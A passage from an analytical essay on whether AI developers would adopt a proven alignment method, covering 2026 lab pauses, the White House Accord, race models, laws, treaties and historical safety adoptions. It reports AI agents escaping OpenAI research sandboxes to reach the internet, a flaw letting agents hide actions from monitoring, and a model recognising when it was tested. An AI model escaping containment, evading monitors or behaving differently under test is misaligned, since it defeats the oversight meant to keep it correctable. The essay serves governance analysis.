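These companies may still believe in the danger. In the adoption rule, a full pause counts as a method that takes away a developer's whole chance of winning, so *t* is 100%. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a developer with a harmless rival pauses only if it puts its own risk of disaster at 10% or more. If the rival has a 20% risk, the threshold rises to 28%. For a method that takes away only a tenth of the developer's chance of winning, the thresholds are 1% and 2.8%. A company that puts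 its own risk at 15% could therefore refuse to pause against a rival with a 20% risk but still accept the method.

The retreats are more worrying for a holder of the method who has to rely on a developer's promise to use it later. Anthropic made its pledge about future systems in 2023 and withdrew it less than three years later, when such systems were much closer. A sceptical developer has less reason to keep such a promise and would probably find it even easier to withdraw.

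### Pauses after the incidents of 2026

By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had said they might support slowing or pausing frontier development. The Future of Life Institute noted that these offers applied only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

OpenAI then briefly stopped training on its own. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training after the break-in at Hugging Face and moved resources towards safety. It paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI promised to resume only when it had "additional safeguards and alignment improvements in place", according to Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement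 backed by Trump*. It also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed its safety requirements.

The second pause lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, restricted network access, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and restarted training on 1 October.

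These measures mainly contain a misbehaving model, so they would help even if nobody knew how to make it behave. Outsiders have not confirmed all of them. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

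Other companies also held back. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos only to a handful of trusted organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. At the end of August the company announced that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. A company does not have to believe that AI could cause human extinction to take such steps, since a model that breaks into other people's computers can lead to lawsuits and lost customers.

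The pauses show that a frontier developer will give up some time for safety even when no law or agreement with its rivals requires it. But the delay was small, since eleven days is about 9% of the four-month gap between closed and open-weight models. The pauses also followed a visible failure, whereas developers would have to adopt an alignment method meant to prevent the first serious failure before they had seen one.

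Less worried developers changed their safety practices less. Meta and xAI joined four other companies in signing a voluntary White House accord on safety controls, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Anthropic took further steps by itself, and OpenAI decided to let in at least some form of embedded outside evaluators, according to *AI #197* by the commentator thezvi. Anthropic and OpenAI had already expressed the most concern, and OpenAI's own agents had caused the best-known incident.

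### What present conduct predicts

Pessimists see this record as a bad sign. They point out that AI capabilities receive more than a hundred times as much investment as safety, and that companies drop commitments when they become hard to keep. They contrast this with cryptography, where experts typically spend two to five years trying to break a new algorithm before anyone relies on it. They argue that people who behave this way are not on course to solve alignment and would succeed only by luck.

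This argument is about finding a solution, but the scenario assumes that somebody has already found one, perhaps by luck. In that case, companies' record on safety practices is evidence only about how they would handle the solution. The usual reply is that companies will adopt a proven method more readily than an uncertain one. Today's practices offer partial protection at best, so a developer may neglect them because it doubts that they work.

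The adoption rule can show how much proof would help. Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability *w* that the method works, and that it does nothing otherwise. If the rival is harmless, the developer adopts it when

*p*(1 + *d*)[1 − (1 − *t*)(1 − *w*)] ≥ *t*

With *t* at 10% and *d* at 9, a developer that gives the method a 10% chance of working adopts it only if it puts its own risk above about 5.3%. The threshold falls to about 1.8% at a 50% chance and to 1% once the method is proven. Proof would therefore persuade a developer that had doubted the method and puts its risk at 2% or 3%, but not one that puts its risk at 0.1%, because that developer also doubts the danger.

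The history of the four practices fits this result. Good experimental evidence on grading a model's reasoning appeared in March 2025 and within months had influenced researchers who already cared about the problem, but there is no sign that it changed anything at DeepSeek or Mistral. Nearly every company adopted training on human feedback without any proof that it would keep a powerful system safe. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of proof from that of profit, and the practices with the clearest commercial value were also among the easiest to copy.

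Proof could still influence a sceptical developer through other people. If one company used the method and kept its customers, its rivals could no longer claim that safety was impractical. Perhaps fewer than 500 people could check the technical argument, but a government institute could check it on behalf of everyone else. Customers might then prefer the system that was less likely to steal from or lie to them. But in 2025 many people switched to more capable reasoning models even though they knew those models lied more often.

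A willing developer may still misapply an alignment method that has been proven to work. Anthropic trained three models with the same grading error before discovering it, though a check of 100 samples would almost certainly have found it. Anyone who has such a method and persuades a company to adopt it should also ask who will inspect the training runs, how often, and whether that person has the authority to stop them.

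## Agreements and laws that could bind an unwilling developer

A company can withdraw a promise it made alone, and the pauses of 2026 lasted only as long as the companies wanted. An agreement with rivals is harder to escape, and a law is harder still. But neither will make a sceptical developer use an alignment method unless it covers that developer, requires the method or a result that only the method can achieve, and gives someone a way to notice when an engineer leaves the method out.

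AI safety rules can require developers to make disclosures, accept audits or use a particular safeguard. A sceptical developer can satisfy a disclosure rule by truthfully reporting that it does not use the alignment method. Under an audit rule, outsiders check whether the developer's safeguards work, but the developer still chooses them, and only a rule requiring the alignment method removes that choice. Companies and governments agreed on many measures in 2026, most of them about disclosure, audits or the speed of development.

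### Calls to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and SmarterX, which produces a podcast about AI, later reported more than 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development.

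The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta could be a sceptical developer, but an employee's signature does not bind the employer. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, officially backed the letter. OpenAI's statement said that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories wanted tools for slowing AI if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they did not promise to slow down or to adopt any safeguard.

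Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman talked about pacing development so that society has time to prepare for new capabilities. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* was more specific. He called for companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, for the industry to coordinate how fast it advances, and for governments to cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI agreed to do the same.

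An embedded evaluator might have caught the grading errors that both companies missed, so the pledge would help the holder of an alignment solution if a company had already chosen to use it. But if the company has rejected the solution, the evaluator can only report that it isn't being used. The pledge also covers only two companies, and both already say they fear the danger.

### The White House Accord

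On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promised four things:

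- internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, including the risks of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical weapons;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the controls and receives the reports.

According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. The auditors assess whether a company's controls work as the company intended. A developer that trusts ordinary methods could therefore pass an audit of those methods without comparing them with those of whoever holds the alignment solution.

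Nobody can enforce the Accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding", and Zuckerberg called it a starting point for industry-wide standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign. All six signatories are American companies, so the Accord does not cover DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai or Mistral, which scored among the lowest on the *AI Safety Index*.

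The Accord's most promising clause for the holder of the alignment method commits signatories to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. If they adopted the method as a standard, auditors would have a specific requirement to check. The signatories also accepted that it might make sense to turn the Accord's measures into law later. However, a sceptical signatory could use the meetings to argue for a standard that its existing methods already meet.

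### What the Accord does in a race model

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Texas A&M economist Li Gan tested the Accord in a model of three competing laboratories. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory uses 5% of its computing power for safety and chooses how to divide the rest between making AI more capable and serving customers. The danger rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge accumulates, so in Gan's main scenario a slower race is safer.

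The laboratories compete for a commercial prize. If laboratory *i* finishes after *T*ᵢ months, its chance of winning is

e^(−*κTᵢ*) / Σⱼ e^(−*κTⱼ*)

where *κ* measures how much an early finish matters. Gan sets *κ* at 0.075, so a head start of one year multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by e^0.9, or about 2.5.

A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total danger by enough. Gan calls the required reduction the *hurdle*. For a racing laboratory it is

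*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

*N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three laboratories, *r* at 0.25% and *π* at 50%, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If one rule sets the same pace for everyone, the hurdle is only *r*, or 0.25% a month. The hurdle is higher for a laboratory that sets its own pace because it ignores two-thirds of the danger its speed adds, and because it can take the prize from a rival by finishing earlier. Under a common rule, one of the laboratories gets the prize however long they all take.

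| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One slows to the common-rule pace, two race | 35% for the two that race | 57% |
| All three race but spend 25% on safety | 75% | 54% |
| A common rule sets everyone's pace | 0.06% | 6% |

The race lasts 18 months without a rule and 69 months with one. The Accord doesn't limit speed, so in the model each laboratory faces the same hurdle and the race continues. Audits might make the laboratories put more effort into safety, but the laboratories would respond partly by racing faster. Gan finds that they also race faster if safety research becomes more productive. With a 25% improvement, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if their speed stayed the same, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66%.

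Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose *κ* so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of the real danger. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, a common rule reduces it to about 4%. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no value of *κ* makes the laboratories race as fast as Gan assumed. The model does not account for how well the Accord's audits would work.

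In Gan's model, laboratories race harder when they have more competitors. When there are two laboratories, they spend 11% of their computing power on capability. When there are four, they spend 95%, the most the model allows. Each laboratory keeps its own computing power when another joins, whereas firms in the work of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues share a fixed pool of resources.

All the laboratories in the model know the true danger, so the effect of a sceptic has to be inferred. A laboratory that thought the danger was a tenth of its real size would value a month of delay at about 1% at most, far below the hurdle, so it would also spend the full 95% on capability. Suppose the other two used an alignment method that removed all the danger from their own systems. Gan divides the danger equally among laboratories, so the sceptic alone would still create a 37% risk at the original speed,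 or 43% at its new speed. If the sceptic used the method too, all three could race without danger. A rule that made everyone use the method would therefore be worth more to the method's holder than a speed limit.

### What competition law lets rivals agree

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, restricts companies from writing such a rule themselves, because agreements between rivals can raise prices or keep products off the market. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) identifies four concerns about cooperation between AI companies: limits on output, price fixing, dividing up markets and sharing commercially sensitive information.

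The companies' legal risk depends on what they agree to do. Felstead counts sharing alignment methods as a useful form of cooperation, because it spreads effective techniques quickly and avoids duplicated work. Companies would take a bigger legal risk if they promised one another not to release any model made without the holder's method, because that could look like a limit on output. An agreement to deny chips or cloud computing to a company that refused the method could look like a boycott.

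Gan points out that US courts judge qualifying joint research and standard-setting by a *rule of reason*, weighing an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. A shared technical standard for alignment might pass that test, but Gan notes that even the Accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns.

Felstead argues that fear of prosecution can deter companies from lawful cooperation. Anthropic asked for official guidance in 2024, the last year in which the US competition authorities maintained joint guidelines acknowledging that competitors sometimes need to collaborate. Felstead suggests new guidance and new laws modelled on existing protections for joint research and information sharing.

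These reforms would help companies that want to cooperate, but they would not oblige a sceptical developer to join. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body through which companies exchange safety information. When Felstead wrote, its members included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI or the Chinese developers. A sceptical developer could also cite antitrust law to justify staying out, and then compete against members that were bearing the alignment tax.

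### What existing laws require

A law can cover companies that would never join a voluntary agreement. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Under Article 55, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. A developer that trusts ordinary methods can claim that those methods already reduce the risks. But the European Commission can order further measures, or restrict or recall a model, if its own evaluation raises serious concern. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

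That power comes closest to letting officials mandate an alignment method, because a developer may have no other way to satisfy the Commission. But officials would first need evidence that the developer's current methods are inadequate. They would face the same testing problem as the holder of the solution, although they can demand access that the holder cannot.

California enacted SB 53, a law on frontier AI, in September 2025. It applies mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, issue a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

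California requires a company to follow its own framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. This helps if a developer has already promised to use the method. But a sceptical developer can leave the method out of its framework, and a cautious lawyer might advise even a worried company to promise less. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the main category.

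The US federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, which allows the government to review new frontier models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) stresses that developers can choose whether to take part. A separate national policy framework from the White House (2026) was still a proposal in July.

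| Instrument | Disclosure | Outside checks | Duty to use a particular method |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | To regulators | The Commission can evaluate models | None by name, but providers must reduce systemic risks |
| California's SB 53 | To the public | Developers describe how they use outside assessors | None, unless the developer's own framework includes one |
| US executive order | To the government, if the developer takes part | Government review, if the developer takes part | None |
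| White House Accord | No duty to publish audit results | An outside auditor, with no penalty for refusing | None |

Lawmakers could require developers to use the holder's method, but the law might then keep developers tied to it after somebody found a better one. Lawmakers could instead require every system to pass a test and let developers choose how to meet it. That would suit a sceptic who trusts ordinary methods, and a good enough test would settle whether those methods work. But GPT-6 Astra learned to recognise when it was being tested, so a system might pass without being aligned.

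Inspectors would therefore have to look at training as well as finished models. Reading 100 random training samples would almost certainly have revealed Anthropic's larger grading error, so a similar check could show whether a developer was using the method. Inspectors would also need access to the records of internal models and the right to choose the samples themselves.

### Liability, insurance and purchasing

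Lawmakers can also make refusal expensive while leaving the choice of method to the developer. Under liability law, a developer pays for the damage its system causes. In many cases a court would ask whether the developer took reasonable care, and it could decide that leaving out a proven method was careless even if every rival did the same.

Liability is a weak incentive for a sceptic, because the damages a developer expects to pay depend on its own estimate of the danger. Suppose an accident would cost $10 billion in damages and the alignment method would prevent it at a cost of $50 million. A developer that puts the risk at 2% expects the method to save $200 million in damages and adopts it, while one that puts the risk at 0.1% expects to save $10 million and refuses. Damages are also limited, since a bankrupt company cannot pay more than it owns and nobody could sue after human extinction.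 Liability is more useful against smaller harms that the sceptic expects, such as agents breaking into other companies' computers.

Compulsory insurance would replace the developer's estimate of the risk with the insurer's. If the insurer put the annual risk of that $10 billion accident at 2% without the method and 0.1% with it, the basic premiums would be $200 million and $10 million. The sceptic could then save $190 million a year by adopting the method, even if it still doubted the danger. The holder would still have to convince the insurer, which has no record of AI catastrophes to base a premium on. If insurance were optional, a developer would probably not buy cover against something it considers impossible.

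A government can also refuse to buy AI systems from developers that do not use the method. Losing those contracts would work like the penalty in the adoption rule, where a penalty of 9% of the prize was enough to make a developer adopt the method even though it estimated its own risk at 0.1% and had a harmless rival. The government could also require access for inspectors in the contract, so that it could discover a breach without waiting for an accident.

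But a government may want something other than safety. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. The Pentagon used its buying power to loosen a developer's restrictions, a bad precedent for safety conditions in general. A requirement to use an alignment method might fare better, since a military buyer has its own reasons to want systems that reliably follow instructions. Government purchasing would put no pressure on developers that do not sell to the government, including those in China.

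### Why large companies might support a mandate

One reply to the 2022 question suggested that a costly method might become compulsory because large companies want to burden their rivals. If using and documenting the method cost every developer $200 million a year, a company with $20 billion in sales would spend 1% of its revenue on it, while one with $1 billion in sales would spend 20%. The larger company could gain more from the smaller one's difficulties than it spent on the method, so it could support the mandate even if its leaders considered the danger imaginary.

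Critics often accuse Anthropic of attempting *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes the rules to serve itself. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, summarised the essay's proposals as compulsory testing and auditing, as for aircraft, with powers to block or reverse a release. The commenter dismissed them as propaganda for regulatory capture. Quartz had read another of Amodei's essays partly as a way of positioning the company, while Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejected the accusation and thought Amodei felt a genuine duty to warn people.

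Motives are hard to establish, but lobbying gives some evidence. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic argued in January 2026 that legislation should begin with transparency, which burdens rivals less than compulsory safeguards would. That summer, other companies signed a letter defending open-weight models, but Anthropic did not. Willison (2026) reports that Amodei denied ever advocating a ban on such models, but wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a competitor's outputs. A crackdown would protect Anthropic's business as well as the public.

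The industry also resists rules that would slow its own releases. A draft of the June executive order gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. The lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), reports that some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the final order allowed 30. This is evidence against the claim that AI companies welcome regulation in general, but it is consistent with the narrower claim that they welcome only rules that burden their competitors more.

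Even a mandate backed for selfish reasons would help whoever holds the alignment solution, if the law required the right method. The greater risk is that large companies would persuade lawmakers to require the methods they already use. A developer who doubts the danger could then refuse the new method and point to its certificate of compliance. To avoid burdening small companies, California exempted those with less revenue from most duties, but this also exempts a small company that builds a dangerous system.

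### Agreements between countries

No national law can reach every frontier developer. When Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in September 2026, their governments announced a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In official statements, they also promised a channel for communicating about AI incidents (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). But the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

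In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Such an exchange could bring the holder's evidence to Chinese developers through officials they cannot easily ignore, but it would not require anyone to act on that evidence.

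Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Xi also called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). But in a speech to Asian and Pacific leaders, Trump opposed any global regulation that might control or restrain the technology and said the United States would not let it happen (Interfax-Ukraine, *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*). Three days earlier, his administration had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal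 closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race could end in defeat, war or the loss of human control. They also argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, American developers have a weaker excuse for refusing an alignment method that slows them down. The paper calls for the United States to improve safety both alone and with China, but warns that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side may misjudge what the other has.

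*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty that relies on counting chips. It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to be fatal if built with present techniques. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that limit. The coalition would also monitor runs above 10²², restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, track new chips from the factory, and press other countries to join, with sanctions if necessary.

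The draft also prohibits anyone from keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or equivalent computing power, outside a monitored site. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that rate, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach the threshold for monitoring and about four years to reach the one for a ban. A developer that doubted the danger could therefore not build a frontier model secretly with so few chips.

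Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years. Their treaty would halt development until researchers could make superintelligence safe. If somebody found a working method, the coalition would have to start permitting large training runs that used it. Inspectors can identify a large run from its chips and electricity use, but they would have to examine the developer's code and data to confirm that the run uses the method, and companies and governments guard that information closely.

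### Open-weight models

Even if a law made every developer use the alignment method, open-weight models would still be a problem because anyone can change them after release. Users could train the alignment out unless the method resisted further training.

This might take very little computing power. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. Further training of a model with 100 billion parameters on 100 million tokens would need about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 1% of the monitoring threshold that Scher and colleagues propose. A few chips in an office would be enough, so treaty inspectors who monitored only large data centres would miss it.

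Openness could also help slow development. In Gan's model, if every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, nobody can get ahead, and all of them slow to the pace they would choose under a common rule. Gan cautions that real releases come late, that companies keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can use what the others publish. A government could encourage developers to publish findings while still requiring them to test a model's resistance to retraining before they release its parameters, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

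## Safety inventions that other industries were slow to use

AI laws and agreements are too new to show what happens when a working safeguard exists but the people who need it don't want it. Medicine, the military, carmaking and the chemical industry have longer records. In the four cases below, working safeguards took about 15 to 35 years to come into general use, for reasons that included disbelief, expense, inconvenience and fear of losing performance.

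### Handwashing in Vienna

Puerperal fever, an infection that follows childbirth, was rare in the early years of Vienna's maternity hospital, which opened in 1784. *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, which re-analyses the hospital's records, finds that in a typical year before 1823 the disease killed 0.8% of patients. The hospital then introduced pathological anatomy, the dissection of the dead to study disease. In 1842 the death rate reached 12.1%.

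By then the hospital had two maternity clinics, with doctors and male students in the first and midwives in the second. According to *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, a medical report from January 1852, mortality was about equal in the two clinics until the hospital separated the students from the midwives. From July 1840 to October 1846, the first clinic lost 2,117 of 18,793 patients, or 11.3%. *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis and His Times* puts the second clinic's rate at around 3 to 4%.

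A government commission blamed foreigners, bad ventilation and dirty linen. Ignaz Semmelweis, who became an assistant in the first clinic in 1846, tried having women there give birth in the position used in the second clinic, but the death rate stayed the same. He also noticed that women who gave birth in the street on their way to the hospital fell ill less often than those who gave birth inside.

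In the spring of 1847 Semmelweis's friend Jakob Kolletschka, a pathologist, died after cutting a finger during an autopsy. The damage in his body resembled that in the dead mothers. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying "cadaveric matter" from corpses to women in labour, and he made everyone entering the first clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The washing began in mid-May 1847, according to Ravel, Pandiyan and Chandran in *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)*. In 1848 the death rate for the two clinics together was 1.3%.

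Doctors had some reason to distrust a few good months of results from chlorine washing, because the first clinic's death rate had swung widely before anyone there washed in chlorine. It dropped to 4.9% between November 1846 and March 1847, and Semmelweis's monthly tables show it back at 18% in April. The popular version of the story, in which the rate falls straight from 11% to 1% and only prejudice can explain the doctors' resistance, leaves out these figures.

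The first published results covered only the last seven months of 1847, and mortality rose again in three of them, September to November. *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (2025) argues that publishing so early harmed Semmelweis's case. His explanation was also incomplete. Puerperal fever occurred where nobody performed autopsies, and he could not say what the deadly matter was or how an invisible trace of it could kill. He later widened his theory to include any decaying organic matter.

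Not everyone ignored him. The 1852 report, which summarised an account from a French medical journal, called his evidence "overwhelming". But it presented his discovery as proof that doctors carry the disease from one patient to another, whereas his first theory was about corpses. A sympathetic doctor who relied on the report had the information for free but could still have applied it wrongly, by washing after visiting a sick mother but not after an autopsy.

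Handwashing took a doctor a few minutes and irritated his skin. Accepting the reason for it was harder, because a doctor who did so had to believe that he had killed some of his own patients. Semmelweis waited until 1861 to publish a full account, and he died in 1865. Maternity hospitals widely adopted antiseptic methods only in the 1870s and 1880s. By then the surgeon Joseph Lister had reported good results with carbolic acid, in 1867, and Louis Pasteur and others were showing that bacteria cause disease. Doctors then had an explanation for both the deaths in Vienna and the exceptions to Semmelweis's first theory.

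A holder whose alignment method works for reasons nobody understands would be in a similar position. Good results on a few models might be luck, and a developer could always find a case that the holder's theory did not cover.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

A *permissive action link* is a coded lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. The idea came from Congress. In 1960 members of its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy visited NATO bases in Europe, where American nuclear weapons were supposed to remain under American control. At a German airfield they found an armed plane with a German pilot in the cockpit, guarded by one young American with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to leave without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist advising the committee, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

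In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those held by American forces. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) includes advice from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who listed four possible aims for the locks: to stop a single deranged person, to meet the legal requirement of American control, to stop American or allied troops from firing without orders in a crisis, and to make a stolen weapon useless. He thought the available locks would probably be decisive against a deranged individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops, but could not fully protect against the use of a stolen weapon. The programme was to be complete by August 1964. A congressional committee put the cost at $23.3 million, which was small relative to the defence budget.

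The military did not deny the danger. At a secret hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that September, General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed that locks would be useful in certain areas. But he worried that in a nuclear war an explosion might destroy a headquarters or cut communications before the code got through, leaving American troops with weapons they could not use. He said that "we can be disarmed in effect" by a device that was hurried into service.

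The committee, which had first proposed the locks, shared part of this concern. Its members had wanted locks on weapons that allied troops could reach, and they thought Kennedy's advisers were going too far by planning them for weapons that only Americans handled.

Wiesner's memo had already addressed the fear about communications. If necessary, commanders could give the combination to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would then be as ready to fire as before. People accept a safeguard more easily if they can switch it off in an emergency, but switching this one off would remove most of the protection during a nuclear crisis, when unauthorised use is most likely.

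In March 1963, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave locks for nuclear weapons in Europe priority over almost everything else. But that August, the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision about locks for the Minuteman, a long-range missile based in underground silos in the United States. The work in Europe also took longer than planned. When two NATO members, apparently Greece and Turkey, came into armed conflict in 1974, the US defence secretary learned that many of the smaller nuclear weapons still had no locks, and it took about two more years to install the rest. By then, commanders had found that the locks let them spread weapons out in a crisis, making them harder to destroy, without giving up control over their use.

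The best-known story about these locks is that the code for launching America's nuclear missiles was once 00000000. It comes from Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who later founded a movement to abolish nuclear weapons. In 2014 the Air Force told Congress that no code of eight zeros had ever been used to enable or launch a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

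Blair (2015) replied by citing the military's own documents. The launch manual in force in June 1973 instructed crews to keep the eight switches on the missile-enabling panel at zero under normal conditions, and their launch checklist had no step for entering any other setting. An official history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, describes a 1977 plan to remove the enabling code from the launch centres, after which crews would have to receive a code from higher authority before they could fire.

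This evidence strongly supports Blair's main point, that until 1977 Minuteman crews did not need a secret code from outside. The popular version exaggerates, because the zeros only prepared a missile to accept a launch command, and the crew then had to turn their keys. The zeros were also not a president's code or the code for the weapons in Europe. The Air Force's denial might be literally true if the Air Force did not count a permanent setting of zeros as a code.

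The command introduced real codes fifteen years after Kennedy's order. According to Blair, it did so to save money. It wanted fewer crews, each on duty more often, so it decided to let one member of each pair sleep during a shift. Until then, a rule had required the two to watch each other at all times, although Blair says crews had often broken it. Requiring a code from outside made up for relaxing that rule.

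Under the strict definition of adoption, a lock does not count if its code is already set on the panel. An AI developer could similarly install an alignment method but set its threshold so that it never interferes.

### The three-point seat belt

When the engineer Nils Bohlin joined Volvo in 1958, there was ample evidence that car crashes kill people. A relative of Volvo's president had died in one, partly because of the faults of the two-point belt, a single strap across the body whose buckle could injure soft organs. Bohlin designed a belt with one strap across the hips and another across the chest, meeting at a low point beside the seat. The wearer could fasten it with one hand. In 1959 Volvo fitted it as standard to the front seats of two models sold in the Nordic countries.

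The three-point seat belt predates Bohlin, who is often credited with inventing it. The earlier Griswold belt also had three points but held its wearer less well. According to the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*, the office was unsure whether Bohlin's version was new enough to patent. He got his patents, including an American one in July 1962, and Volvo let other carmakers use the design. The company asked for no royalties, according to Hagerty's *Three-point seatbelts patent was granted on this day in 1962*. Arrow's information paradox did not arise, because Volvo did not need to hide the invention to be paid for it.

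Volvo tested all the available types of seat belt on sleds and in trial crashes before bringing its own to the United States in 1963, and its belt gave by far the best protection. In 1967 Bohlin published an analysis of about 28,000 accidents in Sweden, which also found belts prevented many injuries. By then anyone who still doubted belts could use the design for free and check both laboratory tests and a large study of real crashes.

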